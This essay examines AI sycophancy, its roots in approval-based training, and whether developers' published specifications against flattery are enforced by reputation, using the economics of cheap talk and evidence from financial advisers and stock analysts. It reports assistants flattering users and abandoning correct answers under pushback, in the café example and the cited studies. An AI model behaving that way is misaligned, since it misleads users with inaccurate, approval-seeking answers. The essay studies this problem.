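# Promises not to flatter in AI model specifications, and whether reputation enforces them

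## Flattering assistants, published specifications and the idea of a reputational bond

Several companies that build AI assistants publish documents describing how they want those assistants to behave, including that they should not flatter users. Some of these companies also report how often their models do so anyway. Each company writes its own document and can rewrite it, but reputation may give it a reason to keep its promises. A shopkeeper or financial adviser who breaks a public promise, for example, can lose customers. Whether AI developers risk a similar loss depends on exactly what they have promised and who is in a position to notice if they break it.

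### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Researchers use the word sycophancy for an assistant's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Suppose a woman who wants to open a café shows an assistant her budget and asks whether she will break even in the first year. The assistant answers that the budget leaves out the rent, and that with rent included the café loses money. She replies that she has worked on this for months and doesn't think that's right. The assistant then apologises for its mistake, praises the thoroughness of her budget and tells her she should break even comfortably. Its first answer was correct, and she had shown that she disliked it without offering any new figure or argument.

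"Sycophancy" is a harsher word when people use it about one another. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a Greek compound of "fig" and "to show", and notes that the human sense, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes a motive. Most AI researchers no longer include motive in the definition. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, since experimenters can seldom observe intent. It separates deference to a user's position (a claim, an opinion) from deference to the user as a person (her abilities, her feelings), and notes that either can be open or can work through tone, framing and omission. The café assistant shows both kinds of deference when it abandons a correct claim about rent and praises the person who objected.

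Training partly explains why assistants flatter users. A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text, then refines it in further stages called post-training, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer those that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and training makes the assistant more likely to agree with users.

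Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence for this account. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four kinds of task, and all five were sycophantic. When the experimenters challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The team then had a language model label 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people had chosen, although truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer.

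Those assistants are long out of date, but the mechanism still applies. For *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which a user pressed a wrong belief, and for each they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model produce many answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored best. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the scores favoured agreement and fell where they favoured correction. So optimisation magnifies an existing lean in people's preferences. Shapira and colleagues suggest the lean arises because raters may prefer replies that feel more supportive, or may share the user's misconception.

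Some sycophancy appears before approval training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim that somebody made in the prompt, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Dropping a stated answer because the user objects, as the café assistant did, was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained one. This places the behaviour in post-training, where the developer deliberately shapes the assistant's manners, but doesn't show that approval ratings alone cause it, because post-training includes other methods too.

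### Specifications and system cards

A model specification is a developer's published description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to publish one. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec and dates from 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone on the staff can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the result. OpenAI wrote it chiefly for human readers. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) primarily for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and credit "several Claude models" among the contributors. Anthropic also uses the text directly in training.

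Both companies say their models may not always follow their published specifications. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, and concedes that training can lag behind the text or teach something contrary to it. Askell and colleagues also warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and promise to be open about the gaps, for example in Anthropic's system cards.

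A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving test results and known faults. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, records that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release to the public, ran to 244 pages. The specification sets out what the developer intends for its models in general, and the card describes how one model turned out. But Chan observes that a behaviour in the specification may have no obvious test in the card.

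People can easily confuse a specification with a system prompt or a usage policy. A system prompt contains instructions that a developer, or another company building on its model, places before a conversation. It usually covers operational details, such as which tools the model can use. The model can read the system prompt while answering, but may not have access to the specification. A usage policy sets out what the developer expects of its customers, so customers are the ones who can break it.

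A more important difference is that two parties agree to a contract, and a court can hold either of them to it, whereas a developer writes its specification alone and addresses it to the public. Askell and colleagues call theirs "a perpetual work in progress". OpenAI argues that publishing the rules constrains it because any change then has to be explicit, but a company can make an explicit change as freely as a quiet one. Leaving aside whether other law applies to published statements, someone who reads a specification has no contract to enforce, much like someone who reads a sign in a shop window.

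### Cheap talk and the reputational bond

Suppose a shoe shop has a sign promising a full refund within 30 days, though no law obliges it to give one. An honest shopkeeper and a dishonest one can put up the same sign for the same few pounds. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication".

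Cheap talk can be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has an incentive to describe her ability truthfully, and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better, so that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. If she has some incentive to exaggerate, but not too much, the firm can still learn something from what she says, though less precisely.

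An AI developer that promises its assistant won't flatter looks more like Sally with her eye on the salary. It wants the public to think the assistant is candid, whether or not it is. The developer has some interest in the truth, since a customer who relies on bad advice may leave, but the promise alone is weak evidence that the assistant is candid.

The trade the shop expects next year could make its sign believable. By refusing a refund on a £60 pair of shoes, the shopkeeper saves £60. But if the customer tells her neighbours and they buy their shoes elsewhere, the shop loses more than it saved. The expected trade works like a deposit that the neighbours can confiscate. A reputational bond is this kind of deposit, consisting of future profit or standing that a party will lose if others see it break a promise. The prospect of that loss gives the party a reason to keep the promise.

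In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when an arrangement like this can hold without court enforcement, assuming managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They found that even if every customer hears of every deception, a firm keeps its promises only if cheating once would lose it more in future profit than it would gain. A firm that expects no such profit has nothing to lose by cheating.

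It is debatable how well this reasoning describes real companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test AI models among what it calls costly signals, meaning statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. A published specification could be such a signal, but only if somebody would notice a breach and care about it. A similar theory in finance holds that a bank's good name works as "a sort of bond", but a book extract on InformIT argues that this no longer explains how Wall Street operates.

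### Four conditions

A promise acts as a bond only if it meets four conditions. It must be clear enough that someone could break it. Outsiders must be able to detect a breach, which for an AI developer means behaviour by a released model that contradicts the published specification. They must also be able to trace the breach to the party that made the promise. Finally, that party must lose more from the breach than it gains. The following sections test these conditions in turn.

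It is harder to show that a company has broken a promise not to flatter than a promise of a full refund within 30 days, but easier than showing that it has broken a promise to care. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts reliably recognised open flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but disagreed about softened criticism and avoidance of critique. Benchmarks also disagree. One, which tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while another, which tests validation and framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini the least. A developer might therefore keep its promise under one definition and break it under another. Developers may not want more precise wording, however. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that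 clear rules make violations easier to identify, but they generally prefer to cultivate good judgment in Claude because, they argue, rules fail to anticipate every situation. Chan worries that pressure to prove compliance could make specifications even vaguer.

The shop and the assistant differ most in how easily a broken promise can be detected. The customer who leaves without her refund knows at once, but the café owner leaves pleased and a year later may blame the weather for her losses. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but they find out afterwards and tell everybody. Klein and Leffler note that cheating becomes more tempting when information spreads poorly, buyers forget or new buyers keep arriving. *Bonding and Nonbonding Signals of Product Quality* (Ippolito 1990) similarly treats the spread of information about cheating as critical to how strong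 a bond can be. Conversations with an assistant are mostly private, and a single fawning reply proves little because the promise concerns a tendency. Someone has to collect many replies and compare them with the specification. Developers sometimes publish accounts of their own failures, as OpenAI did after its GPT-4o model became sycophantic, but Chan points out that without a longer record, outsiders may be unable to tell an isolated lapse from a systemic fault.

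Even when a user catches an assistant flattering her, it may be unclear whose promise failed. OpenAI stresses that its Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes features such as memory and the user's custom instructions. Another company may have built the product on top of the model, adding a system prompt or extra training. The user may even have asked for encouragement. Klein and Leffler observe that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the lost sales fall on the whole industry, and the firm responsible bears only a share of them. If the public concludes that chatbots in general flatter, careful developers lose sales too.

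The last question is whether a developer would lose more than it gains by breaking its promise, and the evidence on training bears directly on this. A shop that refuses refunds annoys the customers who can punish it, whereas an assistant that flatters may please its users. If people prefer agreeable answers when they compare two side by side, some will presumably prefer an agreeable product too, and a developer could gain users by breaking its promise. Other pressures favor keeping it. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) raised the possibility that Anthropic's emphasis on safety gives Claude a competitive edge over ChatGPT and Gemini, and Chan expects evidence of adherence to matter most to buyers making high-stakes decisions, such as those in health care or government. A hospital choosing an assistant for its doctors has reason to ask for that evidence before it pays,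 and its contract is large enough that the developer would not want to lose it.

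## How a track record keeps a human adviser honest

Financial advisers and stock analysts also sell advice that clients cannot fully judge when they pay for it. Economists have worked out when the fear of losing clients is enough to keep an adviser honest. They have also followed the careers of many thousands of advisers and analysts to see what happens to those who give bad advice.

### The condition for honesty

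Suppose a financial adviser, Ruth, has clients who come back every year. Let p be the profit she makes each year because they trust her. Let g be the extra profit she could make in a year by flattering them, for example by telling a man that it is shrewd to put his savings into his brother's restaurant, then charging him to arrange it. If she flatters them, there is a probability q that somebody detects it and traces it to her, in which case she loses all of p from the next year on. Her discount factor, δ (delta), measures how much she cares about later income. If δ is 0.9, £100 next year is worth £90 to her today, and £100 the year after is worth £81.

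If Ruth stays honest, her profit from next year onwards is worth pδ + pδ² + pδ³ and so on, which adds up to p·δ/(1 − δ). By flattering once she risks losing that sum with probability q. Honesty therefore pays if

g ≤ q·p·δ/(1 − δ)

The threshold is the same if she means to flatter every year until someone catches her.

Suppose p is 10, g is 5 and δ is 0.9. The adviser's future profit from trust is then worth 90, so honesty pays as long as q, the chance of exposure, is at least 5/90, or about 5.6%. This is true even though flattery would raise this year's profit by half. If p is only 1, her future profit from trust is worth 9. Even a 50% chance of exposure then costs her just 4.5 on average, less than the 5 she gains, so she flatters.

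Ruth could still be making 10 a year in the second case, because p covers only the profit that depends on trust. If nine-tenths of her clients would stay after a scandal, because they never heard of it or didn't want the trouble of moving their accounts, then p is 1. Impatience also raises the chance of exposure needed to keep her honest. If p is 10 again but δ is 0.5, perhaps because she is short of money, that chance must be at least 50%.

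### Why trust has to be profitable

In Klein and Leffler's model, every deception becomes known, so q is 1. A firm stays honest if its profit from one period of cheating is less than (1 + r)/r times its profit from one period of honesty, where r is the interest rate. This is the condition above with δ set to 1/(1 + r). At an interest rate of 5%, cheating pays only if it earns the firm more than 21 times its honest profit in a single period.

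In a perfectly competitive market, rivals eliminate that margin by pushing the price down to cost, so the honest firm makes no profit and cheats. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality. Klein and Leffler's solution is a price above cost, which they call "protection money" that customers pay for good conduct. A rival can't win those customers by charging less, because they would take the low price as a sign that it meant to cheat. Firms instead compete by spending on things that would lose their value along with the firm's good name, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop, and this spending serves as a kind of collateral. Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) likewise found that good products must sell at a premium, which also repays sellers for the cost of building a reputation.

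Expected growth makes the bond stronger. Klein and Leffler note that a firm whose sales are rising needs a smaller premium, since it has more future business to lose. If Ruth's p of 10 grew by 5% a year, her future profit would be worth about 172 instead of 90, and a 2.9% chance of exposure would keep her honest. But if everyone knows that a firm will close after ten years, it has no reason to be honest in the tenth. Its customers expect that, so it has no reputation to protect in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The bond can survive if customers know only that the firm will close some day.

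All of this assumes that customers eventually learn what they bought. They may learn slowly, and *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay. With advice, they may never learn, because an investment that Ruth recommended in good faith can lose money, and the client may not be able to tell bad luck from bad advice. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) analysed markets in which buyers judge quality imperfectly even after using the product. Better firms still ended up with more customers, because fewer left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in others.

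Such mistakes weaken the incentive, though. If honest advisers sometimes lose their good name by accident, only the additional risk from flattery deters Ruth. Suppose that each year there is a 4% chance that clients wrongly conclude she has flattered them. Staying honest is then worth less to her in the future, and the chance of exposure if she flatters has to rise from 5.6% to about 11.6% before honesty is her better choice.

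### Advice from someone with an interest in the answer

A client who knows that his adviser has a slightly different aim can still learn something from her, even if they will never meet again. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such an adviser will report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Suppose the right sum for a client to invest could be anything from £0 to £100, each equally likely, and only Ruth knows it. She wants him to invest £10 more than is right. If she named an exact figure, he would expect her to have inflated it. But he can believe her if she says only "less than £30" or "more than £30", and he then invests the midpoint of that range, £15 or £65. When the right sum is exactly £30, Ruth would like him to invest £40, which is halfway between the two. She therefore prefers £15 when the right sum is below £30 and £65 when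 it is above, so she has no reason to lie. He could not believe a more precise report. If she wanted him to invest £25 too much, he could learn nothing from her.

Repeated dealings give Ruth a reason to say more than this. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), the client doesn't know whether the adviser is on his side and can judge only by how she behaves. She becomes credible by repeatedly being accurate and useful. But even an adviser whose interests are opposed to the client's will tell the truth for a while to build a reputation, then lie when the gain is big enough. The honesty condition shows how big that gain must be. With p at 10 and δ at 0.9, exposure can cost Ruth at most 90, so she will tell a lie that earns her 100 even if she is certain to be caught. Twenty years of sound advice about small sums is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what she'll say when a client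 inherits a house.

### When reputation rewards the wrong answer

The discussion so far has assumed that money is an adviser's only temptation to be dishonest, and that a good reputation means a reputation for honesty. In practice, clients reward advisers for whatever they can observe, which may not be honesty.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered a firm that has to judge its workers subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model using a boss who needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can work hard to get a good estimate, and the boss has a rougher one of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can check the employee's estimate only against her own, so she has to reward him for coming close to it. An employee who has some idea of her estimate then does better by moving his answer towards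 it. This happens even though the boss only wants to reward effort, because agreement with her is the only evidence of effort she has. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, so that workers have less reason to repeat their supervisors' opinions back to them. A person who rates an AI assistant's answers without knowing the truth is in the same position as the boss.

Checking advice against what later happened does less to keep an adviser honest than one might think. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied an expert who cares only about seeming well informed, and whose audience later sees the outcome. They found that she will almost never report exactly what she knows, and in their main examples she shades her report towards what people already expect.

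Their simplest case shows why. Suppose everyone believes there is an 80% chance that a company will meet its sales target. An analyst does her own research, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and it points to failure. Taking both into account, she puts the chance of success at 63%. Success is still more likely, so she should predict it if she wants to be proved right. Her clients then never hear about the research, which should have lowered their estimate to 63%. In this example, she reports her finding truthfully only if the general expectation lies between 30% and 70%. Bringing in rival experts doesn't solve the problem under Ottaviani and Sørensen's assumptions, because each faces the same incentive.

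An adviser may also worry about seeming biased. Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that this worry can make an honest person lie. One of his illustrations is an investor who suspects that his financial adviser is trying to get rid of surplus stock. A biased adviser always says "buy", so each time the investor hears "buy" he trusts his adviser a little less, even if the stock then does well. An honest adviser who thinks the stock is good therefore has a reason to say that it isn't, even if she has no vanity and only wants him to listen next time. Suppose her information is right 80% of the time and the investor starts out thinking the stock equally likely to do well or badly. Hearing "buy" raises his estimate to about 75% if he is 90% sure that she is honest, but only to 60% if he is 50% sure. If future advice matters enough to her, she protects her reputation by giving worse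 advice today, and in the extreme case the investor learns nothing from what she says.

According to Morris, reputation makes biased advisers tone down their bias and helps clients find out who is biased. Depending on the circumstances, these benefits may or may not outweigh the harm from honest advisers who hold back. Praise from an AI assistant raises the same difficulty as a recommendation to buy, since a flatterer would offer it whether or not the work was good. A developer anxious to avoid a reputation for flattery might therefore train its assistant to find fault with good work.

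Advisers can also protect their reputations by saying less. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) compares an expert who says "do it" with one who says "do it if this condition holds". The condition makes a competent expert's advice more accurate, but it also helps the client detect an incompetent expert, whose condition predicts nothing. An expert who would lose more from a fall in the client's opinion than she would gain from an equal rise may prefer to leave the condition out.

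### Stock analysts

Brokerages employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings, and within months each company reports the actual figure. Few other advisers make so many predictions that outsiders can check. During the 1990s, regulators and some economists alleged that accuracy did little for an analyst's career, while research directors at the brokerages replied that analysts needed a reputation for accuracy among fund managers.

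Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tested this with forecasts that 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses made between 1983 and 2000. They ranked each analyst against the others who covered the same company in the same year and converted the rank to a score from 0 to 100. They then averaged each analyst's scores over all her companies and three years. They had no data on pay, so they looked at moves between ordinary houses and the ten or so most prestigious, where pay is much higher. They compared analysts with similar experience who covered similar numbers of companies, and controlled for the year and the house.

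Accuracy affected whether analysts moved between prestigious and ordinary houses. In an average year, 7.77% of experienced analysts at prestigious houses moved to an ordinary one, and the least accurate tenth were about 62% more likely to do so. Among those at ordinary houses, 2.73% moved up in an average year. The most accurate tenth were about 41% more likely to make that move, and the least accurate tenth about 52% less likely. These effects appeared only when Hong and Kubik compared analysts with others covering the same company. The absolute size of an analyst's errors had no clear effect, perhaps because some companies are much harder to forecast than others.

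Hong and Kubik also looked at optimism, picking out the tenth of analysts whose forecasts were most often above their colleagues' average. Compared with equally accurate analysts, these optimists were 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up. The estimated benefit for promotion is about twice that of being among the most accurate, although the optimism estimate is less precise.

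Hong and Kubik's explanation is that optimistic analysts help to sell shares, which brings their employers trading commissions and investment banking business. If so, the bias should be worst where a brokerage has a direct interest in the company. Inaccuracy did hurt analysts less, and optimism helped them more, when they covered companies that their own employer had recently brought to the stock market. The penalty for inaccuracy was also weaker after 1995, during the boom in technology shares. But these results are significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard, so they support the explanation only modestly. Ke and Yu (2006) instead favour the explanation that analysts bias their forecasts to please the managers of the companies they cover, who can give them better access to private information. Their results held whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment banking business.

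Disagreeing with their peers also seems to hurt analysts' careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over forecasts far from the consensus, even when their accuracy was the same. A new analyst who understands this has good reason to stay close to the consensus, much as Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory predicts.

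### Financial advisers with misconduct records

Financial advisers rarely give households forecasts that are scored for accuracy. But households in the United States can look up whether customers or regulators have accused their adviser of wrongdoing. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, publishes advisers' histories in a free database called BrokerCheck.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these histories to study the whole profession from 2005 to 2015. According to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*, their data covered 1.2 million people. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. A record helped predict further misconduct. About a third of advisers with a record were repeat offenders, and in the 2016 draft by Egan and colleagues, past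 offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry, according to the draft, and PLANADVISER reports that they did so within a year. So about 72 of every 100 offenders were still in the industry a year later, in either their old job or a new one.

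The honesty condition assumes that an exposed adviser loses all future profit. Suppose instead that only the 28 in every 100 who neither stay in the industry nor return to it lose their future profit, and that the rest lose nothing. With the earlier figures, the chance of exposure needed to keep Ruth honest rises from 5.6% to about 20%. This overstates the problem, because some of those who stay in the industry presumably earn less. But it shows how much weaker the deterrent can be when another firm is willing to hire an exposed adviser.

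Firms hire advisers with public records of misconduct partly because many clients never look. PLANADVISER suggests that unsophisticated investors don't know the database exists. Egan and colleagues found misconduct concentrated in firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with less education, more elderly people and high incomes. They argue that some firms in effect specialise in misconduct and serve customers who won't check, while others use a clean record to attract customers who will. They infer this from where misconduct occurs, since they didn't observe clients deciding whether to search. The pattern has lasted. In *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (2024), the same three economists put the share of advisers with a history of serious misconduct at about one in fifteen, and at one in six in certain regions and firms.

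BrokerCheck also leaves out some bad advice. An adviser who praises a client's foolish plan may never receive a complaint, particularly if the client still considers the plan his own good idea.

### What a developer's promise has and lacks

The analysts' records worked as well as they did because several analysts forecast the same company's earnings, and the company then reported the actual number. An AI developer's promise not to flatter mostly can't be checked this way. Some of an assistant's answers are plainly right or wrong, but no later event settles whether a poem deserved the praise it got. Until the café owner has her first year's accounts, she can only compare the assistant's answer with her own opinion, like the boss in Prendergast's model. Even then, she won't know what other assistants would have told her about the same budget.

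A track record must also stay attached to whoever earned it, which seems more likely for a large AI company than for a human adviser. A disgraced financial adviser can move to a firm whose clients have never heard of her, whereas the company would struggle to escape its reputation. But when Ruth flatters a client, she may lose her own living. An assistant has no clients of its own to lose, so the loss falls on the developer, which has only imperfect control over what the assistant says. The developer also replaces its models, so buyers may learn little about a new model from an old one's bad record.

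Other organizations kept the public records on the analysts and financial advisers. A data company collected the analysts' forecasts, a magazine ranked the brokerage houses, and FINRA publishes the advisers' misconduct histories. An AI developer, however, writes its own system card and chooses much of what goes into it. Outside researchers also test models, sometimes using other models to find breaches, but their separate tests are harder to consult than a single register that covers everyone.

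Even a complete register would help only if people consulted it. The hospital choosing an assistant for its doctors is like the investor who looks up an adviser, and the café owner is probably like the investor who has never heard of BrokerCheck. If Egan and colleagues are right about how the market for financial advisers divides, some AI developers could likewise profit from a reputation for candour while others profit from customers who never check. People who consult the register must also value what it measures. Brokerage houses could see which of their analysts were accurate, but they still promoted the optimistic ones.

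## What the specifications promise about flattery

An outside record of developers' conduct would have to compare each model with what its developer had promised at the time. The date matters for OpenAI because the company has revised its Model Spec repeatedly since 2024. Anthropic's constitution leaves more to the model's judgment, so it is harder to say what would count as breaking it.

### How OpenAI's rule developed

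The first draft of the Spec, which OpenAI released in May 2024, listed ten default behaviours, and none concerned flattery. The closest was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) illustrates this principle with a user who believes the Earth is flat. The assistant first mentions the scientific consensus. When the user insists, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI asked readers for feedback on this principle in particular, because it wasn't sure how far a model should go to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

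By 12 February 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On objective questions, the facts in the answer should not depend on the user's phrasing. The assistant can sympathise with a user's opinion, but it should not change its own stance solely to agree. When asked for something subjective, such as a critique of a poem, it should give constructive feedback and act as a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI also changed the reply to the flat-Earther, so that the assistant now says the claim contradicts scientific consensus before adding that it isn't there to persuade anyone.

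Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI added a ban on white lies just above the sycophancy rule. In the ban's example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The assistant breaks the ban if it says it is sure she will, because it cannot know this and says it only to calm him down.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) repeats the sycophancy rule word for word, but OpenAI changed the text around it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, where the assistant should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false or harmful ideas. It also added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, and one of the replies forbidden there includes the line "you mean the world to me". In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how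 assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for flattery because an assistant can defer to a user by accepting a mistake built into the question.

A larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant".

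The new text also says a model shouldn't simply try to please, because one that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). GPT should therefore consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. With the café owner, it would point out the missing rent and leave the choice to her.

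### Who can override the rule

OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. Since September 2025 the levels have been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can set or change system rules. A developer is a company or programmer building a product on OpenAI's model. In both 2025 versions, "Don't be sycophantic" is a user-level rule, so either the developer or the user can override it.

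They have to do so explicitly, however. A hint can override a guideline, as when a request for a realistic pirate voice implies that swearing is acceptable, but only an actual instruction can override a user-level rule. The café owner overrides the rule, at least for tone, if she writes "I just want encouragement today", but not if she merely sounds proud of her budget. OpenAI describes user-level defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity as "anchors for trust and predictability" and argues that an explicit instruction keeps any change visible.

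Users may not know that a company has changed how the assistant answers. In one of the Spec's examples, a company instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks what it believes, the assistant follows that instruction, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the instruction exists. A company could likewise tell the assistant to praise every business plan without its customers knowing, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some intentional deception.

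Some related rules are harder to override. The section on emotional reliance is at root level, so a user can't instruct the assistant to foster an unhealthy dependence on itself. Another root-level section compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant", but adds only that the assistant "may" politely push back, which permits disagreement without clearly requiring it.

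### What OpenAI adds for ChatGPT

The October 2025 text also lists commitments about OpenAI's own products among its "red-line principles". One is that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT should never override any principle above guideline level, which includes the sycophancy rule. So if ChatGPT remembers that a user takes criticism badly, it can deliver bad news more gently, but the memory alone shouldn't lead it to withhold the news. The Spec doesn't explain how this fits with a user's right to override the rule explicitly. Presumably the commitment restricts automatic tailoring but still lets the user ask for encouragement.

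OpenAI also says it will never use system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles. It encourages, but doesn't require, companies that build on its models to follow its red-line principles for ChatGPT. Mowshowitz says the October 2026 rewrite left the red lines unchanged.

In September 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section called "No other objectives", which addresses a possible motive for flattery by forbidding the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. For example, if someone short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the assistant should compare the plans fairly and not push the paid one. The October 2025 wording mentions revenue and upselling but not time spent in the product, although its list of forbidden goals is explicitly incomplete. In March 2026 OpenAI described the section more broadly, as a commitment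 about its own intention to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

The difference matters because a model can flatter users without having a commercial goal. It may have learned to flatter because the people rating its answers preferred ones that agreed with them. Such a model breaks the sycophancy rule but not the ban on commercial goals. If OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT and released the more flattering one because people spent more time with it, OpenAI would break its commitment as the company described it in March 2026, unless it could argue that the extra time was beneficial. This would be true even if neither version had a commercial goal. To tell whether OpenAI had broken the commitment, outsiders would need to know why it chose that version.

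### Anthropic and other developers

In the January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to avoid being sycophantic, or fostering excessive engagement or reliance on itself, "if this isn't in the person's genuine interest". The qualifier probably applies only to engagement and reliance, although read literally it might also permit flattery that is good for someone. The next sentence supports the narrower reading by explaining that reliance is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

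Other passages support the stricter reading. Askell and colleagues rule out white lies and want Claude to tell people things they may not want to hear. They also ask it to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering "empty validation". But flattery isn't among the handful of extreme cases they prohibit absolutely, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties.

Anthropic's promise to be open about departures from the constitution is different because it concerns what the company will disclose. Anthropic could keep this promise even if Claude flattered people, as long as it reported the problem. But the promise doesn't commit Anthropic to testing for any particular form of flattery, so some forms could go unreported because the company never looked for them.

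Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the company wasn't yet using the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027. The draft is therefore not yet a promise about how any released model behaves. People using models from Google, xAI or Meta went without a published specification for longer than users of ChatGPT and Claude. If a developer has published no rule against flattery, a flattering model may still damage its reputation, but critics can't accuse the developer of breaking a promise.

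### Which promises outsiders can check

OpenAI has offered a useful standard for a good rule. Given a realistic prompt, one reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule, with some room for judgment in borderline cases. The promises about flattery vary widely in how well they meet this standard. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

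| Promise | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Facts don't depend on how the user phrases a question (OpenAI) | The same question in several phrasings, repeated many times |
| The assistant doesn't tell white lies (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Questions to which the honest answer is unwelcome or unknown |
| Feedback on a user's work is constructive (OpenAI) | Work with known flaws, and agreement on how much praise is too much |
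| Claude avoids fostering reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest (Anthropic) | Knowledge of the person's life and of what she would endorse on reflection |
| System messages in ChatGPT don't intentionally compromise objectivity (OpenAI) | The messages themselves, and evidence of why OpenAI wrote them |
| OpenAI optimises answers for users' benefit, not revenue (OpenAI) | Records of how the company trains and selects its models |

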